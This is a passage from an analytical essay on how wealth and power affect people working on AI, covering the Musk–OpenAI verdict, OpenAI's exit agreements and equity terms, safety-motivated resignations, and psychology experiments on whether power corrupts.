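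Altman held no shares, so he didn't face the question that Molo put to Brockman, but he could still have wanted power. In the 2017 letter, Sutskever and Brockman told him that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and that his stated reasons kept changing. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and wanted to know how it connected to his political goals. They also praised him for resisting Musk on control when they themselves had not.

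Altman's recorded views on OpenAI's structure were less fixed than either side's story about him suggests. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, Altman mainly wanted Brockman and Sutskever to be happy and undistracted, and said that if they couldn't be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he said at the trial that OpenAI's founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. It is fair to ask whether he applies that view to himself, because three of the four directors who voted to remove him in November 2023 lost their seats and he kept his job.

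### What the court decided

The court didn't decide whether anyone had betrayed OpenAI's mission. Musk's two main claims against Altman and Brockman were breach of charitable trust, which means misusing money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. He wanted OpenAI to dismantle its for-profit arm and remove both men, and he wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The law gave him three years to sue.

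On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal analysis, jurors who reached this answer were to skip the verdict form's questions about what OpenAI had done. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

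OpenAI now describes Musk's lawsuits as "baseless" and says the jury found against him after weighing all the evidence. That goes further than the verdict, which found only that he sued too late. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She later thought the evidence was strong enough for a trial.

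Musk's lawyers promised to appeal, but a party normally has to wait for a final judgment on the whole case, and Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still open. On 19 May his lawyers asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed. By mid-August she hadn't done so, and Musk hadn't filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. An appeal would be difficult because whether he sued in time is a question of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers found that substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. She has appointed a mediator for the remaining claims. In a separate antitrust case, a Texas court will hear his companies' claims against OpenAI in March 2027.

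### Changed motives, mixed motives or the cost of computing

OpenAI's best explanation for changing its structure is that building frontier AI turned out to cost far more than charity could pay for, and more than even Sutskever had guessed. SmartAsset cites reports that OpenAI expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, which is 28 times Sutskever's upper estimate for AGI hardware. In December 2018, after he had left OpenAI and had no stake in it, Musk wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". His agreement about the costs counts against the idea that Brockman and Sutskever merely talked themselves into a belief that would make them rich.

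But the cost of computing wasn't yet urgent when they made up their minds. On 6 November 2017, in the same entry where he said he wanted the b-corp, Brockman put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI had also chosen the goal that required so much money. Sutskever wrote in his July memo that it had to have the best AI results every year. A nonprofit that only studied the safety of other companies' systems could have managed with donations, though it would have had much less influence over how AGI was built.

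The need for capital also doesn't explain why Brockman personally needed a stake worth billions, though competition for staff partly does. He told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people over pay and almost nothing else, and young companies use shares to compete with Google's salaries. According to his own notes, though, Altman was willing to change the structure partly to keep Brockman and Sutskever happy. So part of what Altman saw as outside pressure was his co-founders' own preference.

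It seems more likely that Brockman had mixed motives from the start than that wealth changed him. He was thinking about a billion dollars before he had any shares, and he and Sutskever admitted to Musk that financial return had affected their judgement. In the same documents, he worries about an AGI dictatorship and about treating Musk dishonourably. People who are only pretending to have a mission don't usually scold themselves about it in private, so it is hard to accept former employees' charge, in a 2025 court filing quoted by Fortune (2025), that the leaders had used OpenAI's mission "all along as a facade".

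Brockman stopped writing about OpenAI in his journal in 2023, as Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. His shares gained most of their enormous value after that, so the journal can't show what happened to his priorities as they did. Comparing his priorities before and after would require equally candid notes from the later years, but the only public record from that period is testimony he gave with billions of dollars at stake.

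### The Foundation's share

OpenAI's strongest answer to its critics is that the charity got very rich too, far richer than any fundraising campaign could have made the original nonprofit. The Foundation came out of the 2025 restructuring with about 26% of the company. OpenAI valued that stake at roughly $130 billion in January 2026, more than 3,000 times what Musk had donated. If the Foundation still held 26% just before investors added $122 billion in March, its stake was then worth about $190 billion (26% of $730 billion, which is the $852 billion valuation minus the new money).

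So far the Foundation has promised much more than it is known to have paid out. It committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but set no deadline for spending it. In its first round of grants, in December 2025, it gave $40.5 million, about 0.03% of its stake, to 208 American nonprofits, mostly community groups. But it made these grants only weeks after the restructuring, so they are weak evidence of how much it will give once it can easily sell shares. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026. Altman has suggested that the listing probably won't happen before 2027.

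Even a small part of the Foundation's wealth could roughly double the funding for AI safety. If it gave away 5% of $130 billion each year, that would be $6.5 billion. A tenth of that, $650 million, would be comparable to everything Manifund estimates the field now gets in a year. But the Foundation also has to supervise the company that its money comes from, and when the restructuring took effect, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. If the directors delayed a profitable product because it wasn't safe, they would also shrink the budget for their own grants.

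## Employees whose shares depend on the company they might criticise

Brockman helped decide who would own OpenAI. Most people who work at AI companies have no such say and receive shares as part of their pay, on terms the company writes. They also know things about its systems that outsiders can't see. If they speak up, they may reduce the value of their own shares, and at OpenAI until 2024 they risked losing them altogether.

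### How equity holds people in place

A new employee typically gets a fixed number of shares that vest over four years. Usually nothing vests in the first year, and then 25% vests at once, as Walker (2025) explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. If her whole grant is worth $4 million, resigning a month before that "cliff" costs her $1 million. She has more reason to stay if the company does well. If the share price has risen fivefold after two years, she owns $10 million of shares, and another $10 million will vest over the next two years only if she stays. A rival can offer her a new grant, but it would be priced at today's value and so wouldn't include the gain on her unvested shares.

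Competition for staff has weakened the vesting cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca (2025) reports in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that the official reason was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before they owned any shares. The change also lets an employee who becomes alarmed in her third month leave with some shares.

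Vested shares in a private company are still not cash. The company decides when to hold a tender offer, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

| Sale | Who could sell | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at least two rounds before mid-2024 | Current staff, and former staff often months later | $10 million for current staff, $2 million for former staff |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | About 400 current and former staff with units issued over two years earlier | $10 million, with at least $2 million guaranteed to former staff |
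| OpenAI, October 2025 | More than 600 current and former staff who had held shares for two years | $30 million |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Current and former staff with two years' service | 20% of their shares, up to $2 million |

The first row comes from CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) and the second from Goldman's *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (2024). The Decoder describes the $6.6 billion sale of October 2025 in *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* and Anthropic's buyback in *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

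About 75 people each sold the full $30 million in October 2025, accounting for $2.25 billion of the total. The other sellers averaged roughly $8 million each. Such sales also make employees less dependent on the company, because a researcher with $30 million can afford to resign and never work again. Equity restrains employees most while they are waiting to own their shares or to sell them.

### What OpenAI made leavers sign

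On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, according to her report (quoted in Willison, 2024).

OpenAI could put pressure on leavers by threatening to cancel their vested units. It could also let them keep the units but exclude them from future tender offers, which would make the units nearly worthless in practice. Under the exit papers, leavers who did not sign would be ineligible for those offers. The documents of Aestas, a company that OpenAI had set up to manage share sales, also let the company buy out former employees at "fair market value" whenever it wanted. Employees had told the tax authorities that the fair market value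 of their units was $0 when they received them, so some who had left asked OpenAI whether they could lose all their units for nothing.

OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or bought it back for $0. It also told CNBC that it had offered all eligible former staff a chance to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. But an employee with millions at stake could rely only on the written terms. The company gave some departing employees just a week to decide, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

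Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He expected to give up his equity, which he thought made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say. He remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

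Kokotajlo's choice is an unusually direct test of the case for getting rich, since he had to choose between money and the freedom to criticise OpenAI. In an online discussion of his decision, one reader asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another answered that someone who has secretly promised not to criticise a leading AI company shouldn't lead a safety organisation or work on AI policy, and that Kokotajlo was likely to do one or the other. The second reader seems right, at least about policy, because another donor could replace Kokotajlo's money, but nobody else could have told the public what he thought of OpenAI.

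### OpenAI's reversal

Sam Altman apologised the day after Piper's report. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. A few days later, Vox published leaked documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that gave the company this power. Altman may have signed them without reading them closely, so the signatures don't prove that he lied. In a 2025 court declaration reported by Fortune, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works for its competitor Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew.

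On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to tell former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles, the company also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless it was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the release as covering a majority of past employees. On those terms Kokotajlo would keep his equity, though he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign.

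OpenAI took another month to change its rules on share sales. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies, will treat current and former* (2024) reports that OpenAI promised former staff, including those who had joined competitors, the same selling limits as current staff, and said it wouldn't use its power to force buyouts. Current staff still come first if people want to sell more shares than investors will buy. OpenAI left unclear whether former staff can donate vested equity to charity, which matters to anyone earning to give. It had sometimes let employees do so, but probably only while they still worked there.

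Kokotajlo and the journalists brought about this reversal with help from people inside the company. One employee who resigned in early June told Altman in a company-wide Slack channel that his trust in the leadership was "completely broken", and asked how anyone could trust the company to develop AGI responsibly when it had threatened its departing staff.

### What silence can tell an outsider

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, estimated that over 500 people may have signed the agreements. It found only five who had publicly reported being released by the time it was published. Some former staff on its list had gone on to evaluate AI systems or advise governments, so the public was relying on people who might have promised not to criticise one of the companies they were judging. One former employee explained that after his release he could criticise OpenAI, but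 he had to ask for permission to say that he had once been unable to.

An agreement like OpenAI's makes a former employee's silence nearly useless as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that half of departing employees have a serious safety criticism and that 40% of those critics speak up when they are free to. Someone who says nothing then has a 37.5% chance of being a critic (0.30 ÷ 0.80), so their silence is mildly reassuring. If a contract cuts the share of critics who speak to 2%, that chance is about 49.5% (0.49 ÷ 0.99), almost the same as the 50% an outsider started with.

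But the contract wasn't the only reason people stayed silent, and for some it may not have been the main one. Beth Barnes, who signed it and now runs research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, said she couldn't recall the financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought people held back mainly because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, because they wanted to be neutral experts, and because companies can punish critics informally, for example by collaborating less with them or making life harder for their colleagues.

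Former staff became more outspoken once OpenAI lifted the ban. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024 about confidentiality agreements that stopped them from raising concerns, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports. In April 2025 twelve former employees supported Musk's case in court, and nine signed a letter asking two attorneys general to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring, according to Goldman (2025). One would expect this timing if restrictions had kept them quiet, but the restructuring also gave them something new to oppose, and these numbers are small compared with 500.

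California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has since barred developers of the most powerful AI models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But the act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and it doesn't protect public criticism, which OpenAI's agreement mainly restricted. A researcher who trains models and posts her fears on social media would probably get no help from the law.

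### Leaving before the shares vest

Jacob Coxon, one such researcher, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity*.

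Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". On a four-year schedule, two more months would have earned him an eighth of his grant. He could have waited, taken the shares and donated them, so his departure is decent evidence that he meant what he said. He still has a financial interest in AI because he owns equity in OpenAI, but he attacked both companies, so he probably wasn't trying to raise the value of those shares.

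His sacrifice doesn't seem to explain why so many people listened. The post already had more than 115 million views when Mills reported that he had left before vesting. Most other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. Their warnings may be just as sincere, and some may have been able to resign only because they were rich.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he worried about what a race would force it to do later. His resignation is therefore evidence that an informed insider found the company's strategy too dangerous, but it reveals no hidden misconduct.

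### Asking people before they join

Anthropic seems to share the worry that money will attract or keep the wrong people. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), citing Axios, reports that Dario Amodei is concerned about retaining staff committed to the mission. The company also reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that he had "said no, I would not be happy if the stock went to 0".

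The question is a fairly weak way to screen candidates. Some pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching, and once a question has been in the news, a candidate who cares only about money knows what to say. The candidate who admitted he would be unhappy may have been more honest than many who passed. The question also can't measure how somebody will feel after four years, when her shares are worth $20 million and she has bought a house. Anthropic would learn more from what its employees give up than from what they predict, though it would have to wait years.

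### A letter that the bosses signed too

On 28 July 2026, staff of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a single sentence asking the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. The statement had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 at a later count (Willison, 2026). Many signatories probably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

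The letter is weaker evidence than it first seems that equity doesn't stop people from supporting safety measures, because signing it took little courage. Amodei signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* also quotes a supportive statement from OpenAI. The signatories didn't ask their own employers to stop anything. A pause that binds every company also threatens a shareholder much less than one that binds only hers, because no competitor can use it to get ahead.

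A letter that employers would rather not receive is a better test. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it could use their AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for military work at the time, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Staff with shares were therefore willing to oppose a lucrative deal in public. But losing a contract would cost them far less than halting development, and thousands of their colleagues didn't sign. Some disagreed with the letter, some were afraid, and some were busy, and an outsider can't tell which. Motives are also hard to tell in the case of the letter that most OpenAI staff signed to bring Altman back in 2023, because signing it was a way both to speak up and to protect their shares.

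### The case for staying

Many employees who fear AI stay at the companies without protesting, and they have a serious argument for doing so. Safety researchers can study the most capable models only at the companies that have them. They can object to a release before it happens, while outsiders usually hear about it afterwards. If they resign, the company will replace them, possibly with people who worry less. Coxon described a version of this reasoning in his resignation posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish. By his account, Anthropic's staff understand the dangers well but don't believe that anyone else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to build the technology themselves, which he considers an arrogant gamble.

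*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. So a senior employee could stay and still say something publicly that most companies would dislike. Speaking out may be easier for him than for a junior engineer, since Anthropic would struggle to replace him. His reply doesn't show that staying changes what the company builds.

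OpenAI's experience does not settle whether safety researchers protect safety work by staying at a company. OpenAI disbanded its team for long-term AI risks within days of the resignations of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which could mean that they should have stayed to protect it. But Leike said he left because safety was already losing out to products, which suggests that his presence had not been protecting the team's work very well.

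One objection to the argument for staying is that it suits people who own shares. They would also stay if they cared only about money, so neither they nor anyone else can infer their motives from the decision. That doesn't make the argument wrong. Someone with no equity could accept it for the same reasons, and an employee who stays may be sincere. The argument becomes suspicious when nothing the company did would count as a reason to leave. Unvested shares also weaken an employee's position inside the company, because managers know how much money she would lose by resigning and have less reason to take a threat to resign seriously.

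An employee can reduce this conflict of interest. Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict with her later work, after OpenAI refused to let her donate them or put them in a donor-advised fund. She had already made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of the proceeds. Someone who stays can't sell unvested shares, but she can write down in advance what would make her resign and give the list to a friend who owns no shares.

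## Experiments on what power does to people

Greg Brockman and Sam Bankman-Fried weren't given power at random, so their records can't show how they would have behaved without it. An experimenter can draw lots to decide who is in charge, which rules out the possibility that the people who gain power were already different from those who don't. But the power in these experiments is usually small and rarely lasts more than an hour or two.

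Psychologists define power fairly narrowly. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) defines it as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others who can't do the same in return. By that definition, a fortune becomes power only when its owner uses it to hire people, fund them or vote shares.

### Managers who could change people's pay

For his 1972 paper *Does Power Corrupt?*, the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to manage workers they couldn't see. Half of the students could raise or cut the workers' pay or transfer them, while the other half could only use persuasion.

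*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) summarises the results. Managers with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them (16%). The other managers had no alternative to persuasion, so this figure is less damning than it sounds. Managers with powers also rated their workers' abilities lower than the other managers did, were less keen to rehire or promote them, and more often thought these workers were motivated only by outside reasons such as pay. About 35% wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the managers without powers.

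A manager who gets results by offering money may easily conclude that his workers care only about money. Power could therefore lower his opinion of people without making him greedier. This would explain why the managers who intervened most valued their workers least, but they may have intervened more because they already had a low opinion of them. The experiment was also small. Each group had 14 managers, so the difference in invitations to coffee comes to six people.

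MacLellan found no published replication of Kipnis's experiment, and the specialists he asked didn't know of one. He then ran a pilot with seven students and concluded that modern managers rarely use their powers, because he counted only one use in 12 attempts by managers who had them. But he seems to have counted only threats. Every manager who could offer a raise did so, and Kipnis had counted raises as a use of power. Three of the seven students also doubted that their workers existed, so the pilot is weak evidence about whether Kipnis was right.

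Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran two experiments with about 300 students, about ten times as many people as Kipnis had (Medical Xpress, 2013). The first had a similar design to Kipnis's. In a mock hiring task, they made some students assistants, who assessed applicants, and others managers, who chose whom to hire. The managers tended to see their assistants as less fully human, which is close to what Kipnis found.

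The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is far better known but is worse evidence. Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners, and ended the experiment after six days because the guards had become abusive. But his staff had coached the guards to be tough, and he had no comparison group of uncoached guards.

### Why power might loosen restraint

In 2003, Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed approach-inhibition theory, the most influential theory in the field. They argued that powerful people pay more attention to rewards, feel better and act more readily on impulse because they have more resources and fewer people can punish them. In their account, people without power watch for threats and hold back because they depend on others. The theory predicts that power makes people less inhibited, so they may be quicker to take the last biscuit but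 also quicker to help a stranger.

Galinsky and four co-authors (2008) argued that power makes people less influenced by their situation, so they conform less and act more on the goals they already have. This is useful when a founder has an unpopular idea about safety, but dangerous when the founder's colleagues are right to object.

Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky (2010) reported that power also makes people hypocritical. In their experiments, people who felt powerful condemned cheating more strongly than others did but cheated more themselves. This would be very relevant to AI executives who call for restraint, but the evidence isn't good enough to use. Stapel admitted in 2011 that he had invented data, and journals have retracted dozens of his papers. His co-authors may well have collected sound data for this one, but the result still needs independent confirmation.

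### The trouble with remembering power

In many experiments on power, some participants write about a time when they had power over someone, while others write about a time when someone had power over them, or about an ordinary day. Everyone then does a task or answers questions. Nobody is given any power, so the method is cheap and researchers don't have to set up an organisation for each participant.

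Participants can also easily guess the purpose of the writing task. Someone who has just written about being in charge, and then has to say how many risks she would take, may give the answer she thinks the researcher expects, which psychologists call a demand effect. Remembering a time in charge is also different from actually having power over other people.

Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) tested the concern on 1,632 people in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*. According to the summary that comes with their data set, *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects*, power slightly increased the risks people *said* they would take but had no significant effect on either of two measures in which their choices had real consequences. The team advised researchers to measure real choices and stop using methods that give the hypothesis away.

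Experimenters can also produce the effect unintentionally. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters’ Expectations May Shape Priming Results* describes five experiments by Thandiwe Gilder and Erin Heerey (2018) on cues meant to make people feel powerful or powerless. The researchers varied the cue and the experimenter's belief about it independently. Participants' behaviour followed the experimenter's belief, and the cue made no difference.

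In a popular 2006 experiment, participants who had recalled having power were more likely to draw an E on their foreheads so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to others. In 2016, Many Labs 3, a replication project with more than 3,000 participants, repeated another experiment from the same paper and found no sign that recalling power made people worse at taking someone else's perspective. A failed replication that large removes much of the support for the popular claim that power destroys empathy. It doesn't refute Kipnis, because he gave his managers powers to use rather than asking them to remember having power.

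More favourable findings about power deserve the same suspicion. In *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity*, Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) reported that power made people better at reading others. In one of their four studies, 76 people interacted in positions of high or low power. Two others used subtle cues or memories, the kind of method Schmid Mast later helped to criticise.

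In a study of real workplaces, Trevor Foulk's team induced 108 managers to feel more powerful on some workdays and compared these with ordinary days, according to Carrier Management (2018). Foulk writes that on "power days" the managers reported more abusive behaviour towards colleagues, and also felt that colleagues were ruder to them. Comparing the same managers on different days is a good design, but their real authority was the same every day. They also reported on their own behaviour, so some may just have been more willing to admit to abuse on power days.

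### Leaders who divided real money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people real power over other people's pay through a version of the dictator game, in which one player (here, the leader) decides how to divide money and the others have no say. They deceived nobody and paid participants according to the leaders' decisions.

In the first experiment, 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school were chosen by lot as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision that affected followers sitting in the same room. With one follower, the default was 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more, which made the follower lose 60. Some leaders had three followers, who shared the loss. Some also had a fourth option, to take 150 points while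 their followers lost a total of 180. Having more followers and having more options both increased leaders' power, and each made them more likely to take extra money.

| Estimated chance that a leader took extra | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment bears more directly on broken promises. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked the students what a responsible leader should choose. Only about 3% picked the selfish option, and everybody heard the result. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. After five rounds, 72 of them got two more followers, and after ten rounds they also got the fourth option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

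Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a leader shouldn't take extra. Of those, 54 of the 67 who then gained power (81%) took extra at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 50 of the 94 who gained none (53%). Power therefore made leaders more likely to break their own rule, and the effect is large for a real choice with money at stake (leaders earned $59 on average). But more than half of those who gained no power also broke the rule, so stated intentions were a poor guide to behavior even in that group.

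When the favoured leaders got more followers, their chance of taking extra in all five rounds rose from 20% to 25%, which could be luck. It jumped to 39% when they got the fourth option and the reward for taking extra tripled from $1 to $3 a round. The other leaders' chance stayed between 13% and 15% throughout.

Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's choice with a formula, which in simplified form is:

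*satisfaction = money − guilt per dollar × dollars taken beyond what the norm allows*

Bendahan and colleagues assume that power lowers the guilt a leader feels per dollar taken, perhaps because powerful people notice less of the harm they do. If so, a leader who refused $1 might accept $3 because power had made her feel less guilt per dollar. But she might do the same with an unchanged conscience. If breaking the rule causes her $2 worth of guilt however much she takes, she'll refuse an extra $1 and accept an extra $3. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that having more followers also makes selfishness look milder, because a loss of 60 points for one person becomes 20 points each for three.

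They conclude that even honest people "rather easily changed their moral perspectives" once they had power. The experiment doesn't quite support that, because they describe asking for the students' views only before the game. A leader may have taken the money while still thinking that a responsible leader wouldn't. She would then have given in to temptation, and her values could be the same as before. The difference doesn't matter to the followers, but it matters to someone trying to predict how a rich donor will behave. Tempted people can protect themselves by giving up the option in advance, for example with a binding pledge. People whose values are going to change can do the same, but they'll later wish they hadn't.

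Students who scored high on a personality test for honesty took less at the start, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Power had more than twice as strong an effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone. In a follow-up, Mead and her co-authors (2018) found that gaining power made people with high testosterone feel more entitled and readier to exploit others. Reliably establishing who is most at risk takes far more than 168 leaders.

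### Politicians who barely won

Enemark and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, studied the effect of actual political power by recruiting Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an earlier election. Luck plays a large part in such close results, so narrow winners and narrow losers are on average very similar. A later difference between the two groups is therefore probably due to holding office.

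The politicians played games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to return favours. Holding office made them more reciprocal. This is evidence that power can change people's conduct outside a laboratory, and it counts against the idea that selection explains everything. But it doesn't show that office made anyone greedier. Returning favours helps legislators strike deals and keep them, though it also makes officials reliable partners for anyone offering a bribe. The effect could help or hurt donors. A more reciprocal company founder may return the favour to an investor who cared about safety, but he'll also want to return it to those who put in far more money and want a profit.

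How much people in power can take probably matters too. Berg (2020), in *On the Returns to Holding Political Office*, compared Swedish local politicians who barely won a seat with candidates of the same party who barely missed one. Winning did not raise their income in the short or long run. Income records wouldn't reveal hidden bribes, but the result suggests that a council seat in Sweden offers few legal ways to get rich, while founders of successful AI companies have many.

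How people get power may matter too. In a laboratory experiment by Drazen and Ozbay, elected leaders gave more weight to their followers' wishes than appointed leaders did. Founders and large shareholders differ from both, because the public that has to live with their decisions about AI neither elected nor appointed them.

### Does power reveal character?

Robert Caro, who has spent decades writing about Lyndon Johnson, likes to say that power doesn't always corrupt but always reveals. Politicians on the way up have to hide what they want, and once they have power they can stop hiding it. If he is right, good people should become more helpful with power, and selfish people more selfish.

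Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) tested this idea on students whose questionnaire answers marked them as communal or exchange-oriented. Communal students felt responsible for others' needs, while exchange-oriented students expected a fair return for what they gave. To suggest power, the experimenters seated some students in a professor's chair and others in the visitor's chair. Each student then divided a set of tasks between themselves and someone who hadn't arrived yet. In the professor's chair, communal students took on more of the work, and exchange-oriented students left more of it for the other person.

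Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) got a similar result with moral identity, or how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behaviour in those with a strong one. They thought power made people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral questions and those with a weak one less alert.

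These results suggest that power can amplify traits people already have, but neither is as solid as Bendahan's finding that power increases selfishness overall. A chair is a subtle cue of the kind that has often failed to replicate, and DeCelles' laboratory participants only recalled having power. If power amplified honesty and dishonesty, the gap between honest and dishonest leaders should have widened when Bendahan and colleagues gave people real power. But the gap was there from the start and didn't clearly widen. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, and the sample was small, so the experiments don't directly contradict each other. Still, the evidence that good character protects a donor is weaker than the evidence that power increases selfishness.

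The kind of power also matters. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and links only the first to aggression and exploitation. Money can provide both. A researcher rich enough to resign has more control over her own life, but if she uses her money to fund employees and grantees who need her approval, she also gains power over them. Kellogg School (2011) reports that people whose roles give them power but little status are especially likely to demean others, a finding that applies more to clerks than to admired billionaires.

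The idea that power reveals character offers limited reassurance to someone deciding whether to seek a fortune, because she may not know what it would reveal about her. Most people's evidence about themselves comes from times when others could punish them for behaving badly. How she treats people who can't retaliate is probably a better guide than how strongly she feels about AI safety. Several of Bankman-Fried's colleagues left in 2018 because of how he behaved when he had power over only a small trading firm and its staff.

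### From an hour in charge to years

Behaviour in games has some connection with behaviour outside them. In *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues had political leaders and citizens in northern Mozambique play a game that allowed bribery. They also observed which leaders appropriated community money outside the game. Citizens sent bribes to the leaders who did, and those leaders tended to favour them in return. This supports using games to measure corruption, but it doesn't show that power caused the corruption.

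Bendahan's game probably exaggerates some of what power does. The leaders were anonymous, nobody could catch or dismiss them, and they would never have to work with their followers. A chief executive, by contrast, has a reputation, a board, employees who may quit and journalists who may find out. OpenAI dropped its threats against departing staff within days of the press reporting them. Bendahan's leaders were also about 21 years old and studied business, as Kipnis's managers did. MacLellan cites experiments in which business and economics students cooperated less than nurses.

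Other effects could grow over time, and a short game would miss them. *I Am My (High-Power) Role* (Joshi and Fast, 2013) found that people identify more with a role when it comes with power. If that happens within one experimental session, ten years as the head of a company might leave someone unable to separate the company's interests from her own, or from humanity's. Flattery and expensive habits also take time to change a person. But these are guesses, and it is also reasonable to guess that the effects of power fade, since people may get used to it and stop finding it exciting.

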